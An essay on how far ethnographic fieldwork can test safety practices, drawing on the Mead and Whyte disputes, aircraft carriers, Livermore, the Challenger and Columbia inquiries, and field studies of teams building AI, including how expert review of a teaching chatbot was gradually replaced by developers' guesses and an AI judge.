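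Some researchers who revisit a field site openly accuse the earlier researcher of getting it wrong. In 1928 the anthropologist Margaret Mead published an account of adolescence in Samoa as easy-going and sexually free. Derek Freeman, who had done fieldwork there at various times between 1940 and 1981, replied in 1983 that Samoans were competitive, prized virginity and took offence quickly. According to Di Virgilio and colleagues, he charged that Mead had never mastered the language, had lived with expatriates, and had done only three months of actual fieldwork. He also said the girls she studied had been teasing her. These are good reasons to doubt Mead, but they don't establish that Freeman was right about the 1920s, since he first arrived years after she had left.

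### The dispute over Whyte's corner boys

Marianne Boelen's attack on Whyte's *Street Corner Society* is a good test of the method because it concerns one of its most admired studies. The sociologist Howard Becker, in *How to Find Out How to Do Qualitative Research*, calls Whyte's book a model of excellent methodological practice. Boelen interviewed people 30 to 45 years after Whyte left the North End. A journal published her criticisms in 1992, with replies from Whyte and others.

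According to Whyte, she accused him of bending his interpretation to suit the Chicago School. She also said that the corner boys spoke Italian among themselves, that his Italian was too poor to follow them, and that he should have taken the manuscript back to the people in it. Whyte answered that he had written a full draft before he went to Chicago, and that Doc had read it and suggested changes. He said that showing the whole gang his ranking of its members would have embarrassed Doc and upset the others. Andersson, who worked through Whyte's papers at Cornell University, supports him about Chicago and traces the book to the social anthropology Whyte had learned at Harvard. The charge about language is harder to settle because Whyte wrote down conversations from memory. A recording of one evening on the corner would probably have been enough to settle it.

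Whyte expected the journal's three academic commentators to agree that notes he had typed soon after the events were more reliable about the 1930s than people's memories decades later. None took a position. One said readers could draw their own conclusions, and two thought the question belonged to an outdated idea of social science. This was a poor response, because whether the corner boys spoke English is a question of fact. Whyte's notes are better evidence of what happened than interviews 30 years later, particularly since the people interviewed had had time to read the book and come to resent it.

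But notes can't make up for what the fieldworker never looked at. The historian Donna Gabaccia reviewed the dispute in *The Book That Would Not Die* (Migrant Knowledge, 2020). She found Whyte's reply convincing but thought the book had a worse fault in leaving out the men's families. The corner boys were grown men without jobs who depended on their parents and married sisters. They had failed to become the married providers their community expected, and Gabaccia argues that this affected how they saw recreation, women and the politicians who might find them work. It may also help explain why their rank in the gang mattered so much to them. Whyte lodged with a local family and could have seen some of this, but he admitted he had always found politics, rackets and gangs more interesting.

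Other researchers have done more than Boelen to test Whyte's claims, even though they worked elsewhere. Whyte lists several. Herbert Gans found the same relations between settlement-house staff and corner boys in Boston's neighbouring West End. The anthropologist Scudder Mekeel found that Whyte's account also fitted relations between Native Americans and officials of the US Bureau of Indian Affairs. O. J. Harvey ran an experiment with groups of boys on the link between standing and sporting performance, and his results were similar to Whyte's from the bowling alley. These studies give some reason to think that Whyte's findings apply beyond one gang, though they don't prove that he described every evening correctly.

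### Alice Goffman and the problem of anonymity

Whyte called the North End "Cornerville" and didn't name it in print until 1981, though Boelen had tracked it down about a decade earlier. *On the Run* (2014), by the sociologist Alice Goffman, disguised its site better. Goffman had spent six years in a poor part of Philadelphia with young black men, many of them wanted by the police. She called the neighbourhood "6th Street", changed people's names, and later destroyed her field notes so that nobody could use them against the men.

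Steven Lubet, a law professor, questioned several of Goffman's stories. She had written that police in hospitals routinely checked visitors' names and arrested those with outstanding warrants, so wanted men were afraid to attend their children's births. Lubet's contacts in the city's justice system told him that this didn't happen, but Goffman had reported hearing from officers that it was standard practice. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and readers have no notes to consult. Lubet also argued that Goffman had described committing a serious crime herself, which she denied. The journalist Jesse Singal later concluded that the book was mostly true, but only after working out who some of the people in it were and finding them.

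Joost Beuving's *Problems of Evidence in Ethnography* traces the quarrels over Goffman and Mead to an older problem. Each ethnographer's observations are unique, so nobody can repeat them, and it isn't clear what test should replace repetition. Anonymity makes this problem worse and can also mislead readers about how far a finding applies. Small points out that when a researcher calls a neighbourhood something like "The Streets" and places it in a "large Midwestern city", people tend to read the book as a portrait of the American ghetto.

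Fieldworkers can't simply drop anonymity, because many informants would stop talking to them. As a partial remedy, a fieldworker could leave her notes with a trusted third party, or let a second researcher contact the informants under the same promise of confidentiality. She could also check public records for events such as arrests and court dates.

There are so few frontier AI labs that readers could probably guess which one "a large AI company" was. To protect her informants, a fieldworker might have to leave out the product, the dates and the job titles, which anyone checking her account would need. An employee of the lab could still check it, but a colleague might be the person the informants least want to read it closely.

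### Short visits to AI companies

As ethnography has become fashionable in research on AI, people have begun to use the word for work that involves little fieldwork. Roanne van Voorst and Tanja Ahlin, anthropologists of data and AI, welcome the interest but warn in a commentary that results may be distorted unless researchers engage properly with their field sites. They ask for committed fieldwork, even if it is short, and for trust between researchers and the people they study. They also want attention to data that are subtle, ambiguous or "absent-present", which they think researchers often overlook. An example might be a silence when someone mentions a cancelled safety test.

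A short stay seems acceptable if the researcher already knows the field or is studying something that happens every day. It is riskier if she is studying something people would rather hide. In two working weeks, she has about a 40% chance of being present for a practice that occurs on 5% of days, and the staff will hardly know her yet. If she reports seeing no problems, that is very weak evidence that there were none.

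## Has fieldwork helped to manage other dangerous technologies?

Fieldworkers studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and weapons laboratories long before frontier AI labs existed. They learned much that inspectors and accident statistics had missed, but it is much harder to find a safeguard that anyone changed as a result.

### Aircraft carriers

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to fail eventually, because they are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly linked that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, noticed that a few organisations running such systems had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory implied. They called these high-reliability organisations and began by studying three: air traffic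 control, a Californian electricity company, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes how the researchers worked at sea. Over three years they followed two aircraft carriers, staying aboard for five to ten days at a time. One researcher might stand on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. When the pace allowed, they typed up notes every few hours.

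*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that rank mattered much less during flight operations on an aircraft carrier than the researchers had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flights if something looked wrong, without asking a superior first, and nobody punished him for being mistaken. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing with one another, and rarely needed a senior officer to settle a disagreement.

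Landings are the best example of what the researchers gained by being there. An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a cable with a hook, and the crew has to set four engines below deck to suit its weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy a plane can tear the hook out, and one set for too light a plane may let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people listen in while the crew calls out the settings. The researchers first took the calls for chatter, but later realised that experienced sailors were listening only for anything that departed from the routine.

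By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the USS Enterprise 250,000 times, with about a million engine settings, and there was no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong setting. But the Navy didn't record wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so its statistics couldn't show whether the crew never made mistakes or made many and caught them. The researchers could at least see how the crew caught mistakes.

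They also saw what happened when the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea. They passed, but the referees had adjusted the evaluation to allow for the lost time, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Anyone who saw only the result would have concluded that the ship was ready.

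It is less clear which features made the carriers reliable. About half a ship's officers left each year. Rochlin and colleagues argued that this turnover helped, because nearly everyone was always teaching or learning and so had little chance to become complacent. But air traffic controllers, who changed jobs much less often and kept aircraft at least five miles apart, were also very reliable. So high turnover can't be necessary for reliability, and it may have been a handicap that the Navy had learned to overcome.

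### Had the researchers gone native?

The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good safety records and didn't compare them with bad ones. Unreliable organisations might also let junior staff stop the work, or have a dozen people check each step. Bourrier replies that the group never meant to test a sample. That is a fair defence of the fieldwork, but it doesn't justify the later use of its findings as instructions for making organisations safe. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts points out that the group studied only parts of larger organisations. Flight operations may not have been typical of the ship, let alone the Navy. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

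Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. There is some evidence for this. The researchers published in the Navy's own journal, thanked the Navy as their "gracious host", and concluded that carriers needed experienced sailors and plenty of time at sea, which the Navy could quote when it asked for money. La Porte had been a Marine attack pilot. But they also reported the damage done by the shortened training, and described the Navy as reluctant to admit when it wasn't ready. They suggested that an overloaded exercise might have contributed to the Enterprise, one of the two ships they studied, running aground off San Diego.

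*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) adds that Perrow and his ally Scott Sagan relied on documents written after things had gone wrong. This left them poorly placed to describe an ordinary day's work.

Sagan, a political scientist, had a different objection. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he went through the records and found a series of close calls, even though the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He concluded that organisations hide their mistakes, that backup systems add new ways to fail, and that luck may account for much of a clean record. He called Perrow's theory pessimistic and the Berkeley theory optimistic. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of the optimists' assumption that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

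La Porte denied that the theories were rivals and presented his group's work as a continuation of Perrow's, but Perrow disagreed. Rochlin came to regret the label "high-reliability" and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better, because it didn't imply that an organisation had reached some fixed standard.

The fewer chances an organisation has had to fail, the more of its safety record luck could explain. If a crew has made a million settings without losing an aircraft to a wrong one, the true rate of such losses is probably below three in a million, by the same calculation as for the AI system in the hospital, so luck can't explain much of that record. Nuclear crises are rare, so having survived all of them is far weaker evidence of safety, and much the same is true of an AI company's never having had a catastrophe.

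The label also causes trouble after an accident. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and sank it. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF 2003), two crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain hadn't done so, and the submarine had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If an organisation can lose the label that quickly, having held it recently is weak evidence that it is reliable now.

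The Berkeley group didn't try to make the carriers safer. Rochlin wrote that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there". Others drew the practical lessons, especially in hospitals, after a 1999 report by the American Institute of Medicine on deaths from preventable errors. Bourrier thinks this research inspired some voluntary error-reporting schemes, if only indirectly. She also complains that "high-reliability organisation" has become a marketing label that companies want for their image.

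### Weapons scientists at Livermore

In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, home of one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that he had planned to do fieldwork in Africa. Like others who study up, he had difficulty getting access. Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* notes that secrecy forced him to rely on interviews instead of participant observation for his book of that name.

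MIT News reported in 1996 that the scientists did not fear the weapons they built, that three-quarters were active Christians, and that a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. (A survey would be a better way to establish the three-quarters figure.) Secrecy also affected their home lives. According to MIT Technology Review, one scientist's wife learned what his project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

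Gusterson's most safety-relevant claim is that a nuclear test was a rite of passage that made the scientists who ran it more certain that competent people could control nuclear weapons. They had to overcome enormous technical obstacles, and success also made them more confident about the political and military setting in which a government might use the bombs. But a successful test shows only that the device works, not what a president will do in a crisis. Anyone who relies on the designers' reassurance should therefore ask where it comes from, which an inspector checking the laboratory's procedures would have had no reason to do.

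The claim is hard to verify from interviews, because people who already believed the weapons were controllable may have been more likely to take the job. There is also no sign that Livermore changed a safeguard because of the book, and Gusterson went there to understand the scientists, not to advise them.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were meant to seal the joints of its booster rockets. A presidential commission found that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years, and that on the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned NASA about the cold. The commission's report gave the impression that managers had broken the rules and knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule.

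The sociologist Diane Vaughan also believed this, and chose the case as an example of misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she discovered in the 13th month of her research that she was wrong. She had picked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations to study in depth, and all three turned out to comply with NASA's rules. For example, the commission had been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a launch restriction, which its members took to mean that he ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document showing that engineers had carried out an extra review. Outsiders had misunderstood what the practice meant inside NASA, as in Geertz's example of the wink.

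Vaughan called what had really happened the normalisation of deviance. A group gradually comes to treat as normal something that its own standards once counted as a fault. With the O-rings it went roughly like this:

1. After a flight, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring. The design didn't allow for any erosion, so they treated it as a possible danger.
2. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much.
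3. Engineers and managers together classed it as an "acceptable risk", and the shuttle flew again.
4. It came back safely, which they took as evidence that the analysis was right.
5. When a later flight had worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

A frontier lab could follow the same path if each new model did slightly worse on a safety test than the last and nothing bad happened after its release.

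NASA's engineers thought their calculations had shown that the shuttle was safe. The commission member Richard Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, but someone playing that game knows about the bullet. The warnings were also mixed, since several good flights might follow a bad one. In January 1985, gas reached the backup O-ring during a launch that followed three unusually cold nights. The engineers realised that they needed data on cold weather, but felt they could wait to run the tests because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. When it returned a year later, they had no figures to support their worries.

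Vaughan also explains why NASA's safety reviews didn't stop this. At the lowest level, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the same matter got two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors visited rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had classed as serious. She calls this "structural secrecy", because the way NASA was organised kept the danger out of sight without anyone having to hide it.

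Vaughan did not witness any of this herself. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and many interviews of her own. Her study therefore supports asking an ethnographer's questions, but it isn't evidence for spending a year on site. The archive was better than being there in one respect, because it let her follow nearly a decade of decisions. But she had access to it only because seven people had died and a presidential commission had demanded every document about the boosters.

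She criticises the commission for hindsight. Fifteen working engineers joined the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Her own choice of case has a similar problem, because she studied a risk that ended in disaster. Engineers routinely accept flaws in experimental machines, and most of those flaws never kill anyone.

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and they had mostly minor corrections. The exception was Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the launch. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. His complaint has some merit, since he had noticed the danger while working in the same culture.

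### Explaining one accident and failing to prevent the next

In the last paragraph of her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another shuttle accident. Vaughan (2006) recalls in *NASA Revisited* that NASA never called her. Other organisations took an interest, and the book helped to improve several safety programmes, including one for nuclear submarines.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch a piece of foam from the fuel tank had punctured its left wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, worried engineers asked for military photographs of the damage, and managers refused.

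Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the investigation, read Vaughan's book about two weeks after the accident and later added her to his staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the histories of the O-rings and the foam. It describes NASA's experience of past damage as an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each new problem, and concludes that the organisational causes of the Challenger accident "have not been fixed".

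This isn't independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, notes that she wrote most of that chapter herself, and the investigators had read her book before they met her. Better evidence comes from a comparison that the investigators made on their own. They looked at other faults from the same period and found that NASA had stopped launching to repair some of them, such as faulty wiring, which had a clear link to losing a mission. NASA therefore didn't accept every flaw, only those that looked minor and kept coming back.

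The investigators also found a large gap between what NASA said and what it did. NASA told them that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, much like the rule on the carriers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that this claim "did not reflect reality". NASA and the Navy might have scored the same on a questionnaire about official rules.

Still, NASA was told what was wrong without an ethnographer's help. In 1990 government auditors reported that it lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. In 1999 a review team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, which is close to the core of Vaughan's idea. Inspection had a mixed record, since a safety panel had given the programme a passing grade in 1996. But NASA had a reasonable diagnosis four years before Columbia and didn't do enough about it,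 and it isn't obvious that more fieldwork would have changed that.

The fatal flaw is also easier to pick out after the accident. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official risk category as the booster joints. A fieldworker at NASA in 1985 might have noticed that people were getting used to damage, but she would have struggled to tell which damage mattered most.

Vaughan tried to arrange a real test of fieldwork at NASA. At a dinner with the agency's leaders after the report came out, she suggested placing ethnographers throughout NASA and replacing them every year, before they absorbed its culture. Resident inspectors and bank examiners face the same risk. The manager of the International Space Station liked the idea, and Vaughan wrote a proposal in January 2004. But NASA headquarters had already invited bids for a study of culture across the whole agency. It gave applicants about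 three weeks at first and required data on change within six months. In February the station manager dropped Vaughan's project because he feared that its results might conflict with those of the larger study.

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without another fatal accident. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 safely even if nothing had changed. NASA also altered the fuel tank, so no one can say how much of any improvement came from the sociology.

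### Watching the police

Governments sometimes commission observation before a disaster. The Government Anthropology & Ethnography Network's *Putting Anthropology and Ethnography into Policy Practice* (2026) describes an example from British policing. In 2015 England and Wales made coercive control, a pattern of domination by a partner or relative, a crime. Researchers from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, later accompanied officers in two forces for 44 full shifts, more than 350 hours in all, and asked them questions as they worked.

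Some officers didn't understand the offence well, and others understood it but were reluctant to use it, partly because they thought it required a lot of evidence. Crime figures could have shown that the police seldom used the law, but they couldn't have shown that training alone wouldn't fix the problem. The whole study took the equivalent of about nine or ten weeks of full-time work, so useful observation doesn't always have to last a year.

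The network promotes ethnography, and it published five of the 17 cases that people submitted about their own work, so the published cases are unlikely to include failures. It reports that the policing research contributed to a Home Office review in 2021 and that the researchers have since advised officials in Australia and Canada. It doesn't identify any change in how the police enforce the law.

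## What have fieldworkers found inside the teams that build AI?

In the 1980s and 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among people who built AI at several university laboratories. Many of them worked on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist, such as a doctor, by applying a long list of rules. A "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, asked the specialist how he or she reached conclusions and turned the answers into rules. Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers to learn how their assumptions affected the programs.

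### What the engineers left out of "knowledge"

Forsythe found that the engineers had a narrow idea of knowledge. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay on her work by Daniel Roy, lists their assumptions. They thought it was fairly obvious what knowledge was. They believed that experts had it and novices didn't, that all of it was in the expert's head, and that it was equally valid everywhere. They also assumed that experts reasoned by formal rules, much as the engineers' programs did. They paid little attention to common sense or to tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't easily explain. For example, a doctor may know which nurse to ask about a patient, but an engineer with this view would probably never write that down.

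Two of the engineers' habits were clear mistakes of method. They interviewed experts but didn't watch them work, so they couldn't detect gaps between what the experts said and what they did. Most of the systems also relied on a single expert, whom the engineers took to represent the whole field. A medical program made this way contained one doctor's beliefs about how he made diagnoses.

The engineers also left a lot out when they described their own work. Forsythe connected these omissions with the "knowledge cliff", a known weakness of expert systems: a program could do well on the cases its builders had in mind, then fail abruptly on one slightly outside them. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their assumptions were partly to blame.

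Daniel Roy objects that she studied only one part of AI. These engineers had to write everything down as rules, so they understandably came to think of knowledge as rules. Other AI researchers had already argued that any way of representing knowledge leaves things out and favours some conclusions over others. This is a reasonable objection to treating her engineers as typical of AI researchers. It doesn't defend the expert systems, though, and Roy agrees with her that something is lost when an engineer extracts knowledge from an expert.

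Forsythe's finding mattered for safety at any hospital thinking of relying on such a program, because good test results wouldn't have shown where the program would suddenly fail. Today's language models learn mostly from huge amounts of text, so this particular mistake is largely out of date. But the people who build them still have to decide what counts as a good answer, and still ask experts for help.

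### Who decides what the right answer is?

Later fieldworkers had a model in *Laboratory Life*, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's account of how biologists produce scientific facts in their daily work. Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, took a similar approach to a computer science laboratory at a European technical institute, where he stayed from November 2013 to December 2015. He focused on what computer scientists call the "ground truth", a set of examples that people have already marked with the right answers. Designers use part of it to build an algorithm and the rest to test it.

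Suppose the ground truth contains 48 marked targets, and an algorithm finds 30 of them but also picks out 12 things that aren't targets. Its recall, the share of targets it found, is 30/48, or about 0.62. Its precision, the share of its picks that were right, is 30/42, or about 0.71. Both numbers depend on somebody's decision about what the 48 targets were, even though they look objective.

That is easy enough if the targets are faces or cars. But the laboratory was working on saliency, the question of which parts of a picture attract attention, and people disagree about that. In 2007 another group, Liu and colleagues, had avoided the disagreement by redefining the problem as finding the one most noticeable object. They collected 130,099 pictures and kept the 20,840 that, in their opinion, had only one such object. Three workers then drew a rectangle around it in each picture. Liu and colleagues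 kept the pictures on which the rectangles mostly overlapped, about 13,000, and had nine more workers label 5,000 of those. Narrowing the collection to 13,000 had removed nine-tenths of it, including the pictures that people were most likely to argue about, so an algorithm could score very well on the rest and be useless on a photograph of a busy street.

Using rectangles as the ground truth had another flaw. In 2008 Wang and Li pointed out that an algorithm that traced an object's outline accurately could score lower than a cruder one that filled the whole rectangle. They traced the outlines in 300 pictures by hand to correct this, but they kept the same definition of the problem the algorithms were meant to solve, as did most later researchers.

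The researchers Jaton followed wanted an algorithm that could handle cluttered pictures with several objects and faces, so they had to make a new ground truth. They chose 800 pictures, 632 of them with faces. At one meeting, a researcher suggested leaving out a photograph of basketball players because people might mark a face as important only because they recognised it. The group spent about $950 on a crowdsourcing service, through which 30 workers drew rectangles around whatever caught their attention. The researchers expected these workers to trace outlines badly, or too slowly and expensively, so they spent a week doing the tracing themselves. A conference then rejected their paper.

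Much of this history was available without fieldwork, since Liu and colleagues had published how they chose their pictures. Because Jaton was there, he could add the arguments that never reach a published paper, such as the one about the basketball players. He also took part in the project and seems to have helped balance the collection of pictures, so he was partly studying his own work. It isn't entirely clear how long he spent on this. The publisher's description of his book on the laboratory, *The Constitution of Algorithms*, refers to a four-year study, while he has elsewhere mentioned 30 months with AI teams.

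The finding is only descriptive for saliency, because little harm follows if a program misjudges which part of a holiday photograph people will look at. Jaton argues more broadly in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that knowing how people make ground truths can show why algorithms spread false information or biased judgements, and could lead to better regulation. He adds that generative AI also depends on ground truths, even where its makers use them only for evaluation. This seems right, and it matters for safety when a test scores something dangerous. If a lab built a test for deception using only the examples on which all its raters agreed, a good score would be weak evidence about subtler lies.

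Two other studies of AI laboratories are descriptive and harder to connect to safety. *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl's laboratory ethnography of computer vision, reports that making a benchmark dataset took a lot of unnoticed work to keep the people involved cooperating. Hoffman studied how members of two university AI labs balanced scientific understanding against building something usable.

### How experts dropped out of an evaluation

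A team at a private American university had a similar problem in 2025, when it was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The university's teaching consultants already gave such advice, and the developers wanted the chatbot to answer as a consultant would. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team worked. Szymanski joined the three developers for 12 weeks that summer, observed them for 70.8 hours, and had access to their emails and chat channels.

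The developers began by looking for what they called "gold standard" conversations, which they could use to train and test the chatbot. Their plans changed several times:

1. They hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording might change the conversations and discourage lecturers from coming.
2. They recorded a few staged consultations. These were too few, and the transcripts needed too much cleaning.
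3. They built a simulator, a program that played the part of a lecturer asking for advice. Eighteen experts typed replies to it, which produced more than 130 dialogues. An AI model judged whether the simulated lecturer's questions were realistic.
4. This still wasn't enough to train on, so the developers generated synthetic dialogues in the same style, expanding the dataset to 1,000. They had no time to check these directly, and only assessed the chatbot after training it on them.

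The experts' role in scoring the chatbot shrank in much the same way. To save time, the developers had an AI model rate each answer against written criteria. They drafted the criteria from advice they found online, decided the draft was too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. Some experts had trouble remembering whether they were supposed to judge the chatbot or the criteria. The experts also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the model's scores, so they made only small edits.

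The developers next asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but this proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating because they felt they had worked with the experts long enough to know roughly what the experts would say. They then tried different instructions for the AI judge until its rankings came closer to the ratings by experts and developers. The judge's agreement with human raters was therefore partly agreement with developers' guesses about what experts would think.

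Each of these decisions was reasonable for three people with a deadline, but together they meant that the experts had checked much less than someone reading the final scores might suppose. Szymanski had notes from when the developers made each decision, so she didn't have to rely on their memories, though she could probably have learned most of the sequence from the interviews she also did at the end.

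The developers also dropped criteria. The technical lead explained that if most answers got perfect scores on a criterion, perhaps it wasn't important, and they would try another that separated their chatbot from a rival model. This is sensible for comparing two models, but it would be a bad way to choose a safety test. Suppose a chatbot and its rival have always kept lecturers' personal problems confidential. A confidentiality test wouldn't distinguish between them, but it would show whether a later version of either had become worse.

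Nobody's safety depended much on this chatbot, but the finding matters for safety at companies that cite expert review as a safeguard. It is a reason to ask how many of the final ratings the experts made themselves. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because Szymanski and colleagues studied only one small university team. They also stopped before anyone had used the chatbot for long. Szymanski had worked extensively on involving experts in evaluations, so she was more likely than most people to notice when they dropped out.

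### Other people get a say

The developers of the teaching chatbot could settle most disagreements among themselves. In *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman found that this is harder once a system affects people in other departments. They spent 726 hours over seven months observing the work around an AI hiring system at a large European multinational they call MultiCo. They attended 110 meetings and 27 selection events as observers, and interviewed candidates and staff.

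Every year more than 10,000 people applied for about 100 trainee places at MultiCo. The company had begun asking them to play computer games that were supposed to measure traits such as assertiveness. An algorithm compared each applicant's traits with those of 40 top-performing employees and gave a percentage match.

In a pilot, the company found that its assessors tended to choose extraverts, even though the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The human resources (HR) managers concluded that the assessors were biased, and mentioned this at every final selection panel to explain why they needed AI. The evidence was weaker than they thought, because forty people is a small group and MultiCo had identified them by performance appraisals, which may have biases of their own. If the company had favoured extraverts for years, the introverts it did hire may have been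 unusually good in other ways, so their success wouldn't show that introverts in general make better trainees.

Van den Broek and colleagues argue that the AI system changed what people at MultiCo meant by fairness. HR staff had mostly meant keeping personal bias out. They removed CVs from assessment events and challenged managers who rejected somebody for not fitting the culture. The system introduced the standards that the algorithm should be accurate and that everyone should face the same cut-off score. HR also wanted a person at every step who could correct the system's mistakes.

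The last two standards conflict, because whenever a recruiter overrules the score, two applicants with the same score may get different results. After the launch, HR staff departed from the fixed cut-off, managers overruled the algorithm, and applicants complained or tried to game the tests. The data scientists blamed the users for using the system incorrectly. This was an old complaint, as the title of Forsythe's essay "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics" shows.

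This finding has limited relevance to safety. Companies often promise to keep a "human in the loop" as a safeguard, and critics often worry that the human will approve whatever the computer recommends. At MultiCo, people did overrule the computer, but the company hadn't settled when they should. An inspector who checked only whether a human could intervene would have missed that uncertainty.

Van den Broek and colleagues began observing the company in October 2018, a month after the launch, so their account of what came before is less reliable. For 2017, when everyone supposedly agreed about fairness, they had to rely on documents and on what people told them later. It's quite possible that people had disagreed all along and that the algorithm gave them a new occasion to argue.

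*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) describes trouble between two groups of developers at a Norwegian banking and insurance company. A temporary team of seven was building AI to help staff process insurance documents, and a permanent product team was going to take it over. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers spent ten days in the office with each team, observed ten meetings and carried out 18 interviews.

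The innovation team worked on the project full time. The product team had its own plans and might, according to one member, give AI 10% of its time "if we're lucky". The product team had to approve any changes to its code, and the researchers saw this cause delays. At a meeting to review their work, members of the innovation team wrote that the collaboration sometimes felt like "a cold shoulder". The product team then moved to the floor below, but one of its members said this made no difference.

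Most of what Stray and colleagues report is descriptive and would interest a manager more than a safety researcher. The exception is an incident in which somebody connected an AI component to an application that advisers used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions. A member of the product team said it felt as if the other team had gone into their application and changed it, and that the developers hadn't talked to each other directly. The teams did have formal coordination, through status meetings between their managers.

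This matters for safety because the people responsible for a system can't respond well to a failure if they don't know what has changed. But the evidence comes from one person, a member of the team with the grievance. The fieldwork also ended before the planned handover, so Stray and colleagues can't say whether the product team understood the AI by the time they had to maintain it.

### What happens to ethical worries?

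Ethics and safety staff are an obvious group to study to find out whether safeguards work. Research suggests that ethics staff are often in a weak position. Ali and colleagues (2023) call them "ethics entrepreneurs". Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) write in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that these staff are often only partly connected to an organisation's main decisions. They also cite research showing that some members of a development team have more freedom to criticise than others. Both findings matter for safety wherever a company relies on its ethics staff to stop something.

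Critics usually attribute this weakness to commercial pressure. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose to study AI for combating human trafficking, where that explanation works less well because most people presumably believe in their work. Their study is based only on 14 interviews with police officers, researchers, charity workers and company staff.

They argue that good intentions don't determine what someone will recognise as an ethical problem. For example, developers may treat certain features of an online escort advertisement as signs of trafficking, though the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer might see this overlap as a problem of accuracy, while a charity worker might think about whom the police will bother. If the organisation treats the problem as purely technical, people may never raise it as an ethical issue.

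Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which an ethical worry can get lost. Somebody has to notice a problem, judge it important, be able to act, and get the result built into the system or its rules. Many worries get only partway through these steps, and people narrow them or put them off. Their account helps explain how a safeguard could fail without anyone acting in bad faith.

But interviews are a weak way to test it. People can't report problems they never noticed, and they may remember having had good reasons for dropping a concern. Eleven of the 14 interviewees also came through professional connections or referrals, so they may have been more thoughtful about ethics than their colleagues. A fieldworker could pick one worry, record the date someone first raised it, and check what had happened to it six months later.

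### Getting close to the frontier labs

None of the studies above took place at a frontier lab. The teams that admitted fieldworkers were mostly at universities or in companies that wanted to use AI in their own business. Some had their own reasons for agreeing. Jaton told the blog CaMP Anthropology that members of his laboratory shared his doubts about public debates on algorithms and saw a chance to present themselves more realistically. Another researcher, who did dissertation fieldwork in a machine-learning laboratory, wrote for the same blog that the group was particularly reflective about its work, and that many of its social processes would probably have stayed hidden if it hadn't been. If open and reflective groups are more likely to let fieldworkers in, these studies may make AI development look more thoughtful than it usually is.

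Large technology companies do employ ethnographers of their own, who can stay much longer than a visitor. Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) describes them as people who tend to see themselves as permanent outsiders, even though they help their employers find new markets. They may well know more about these companies than any academic. But an employer can usually decide what they study and whether anyone outside reads it, so their findings are of limited use for checking the company. (Embedded evaluators also get inside, but to assess particular risks.)

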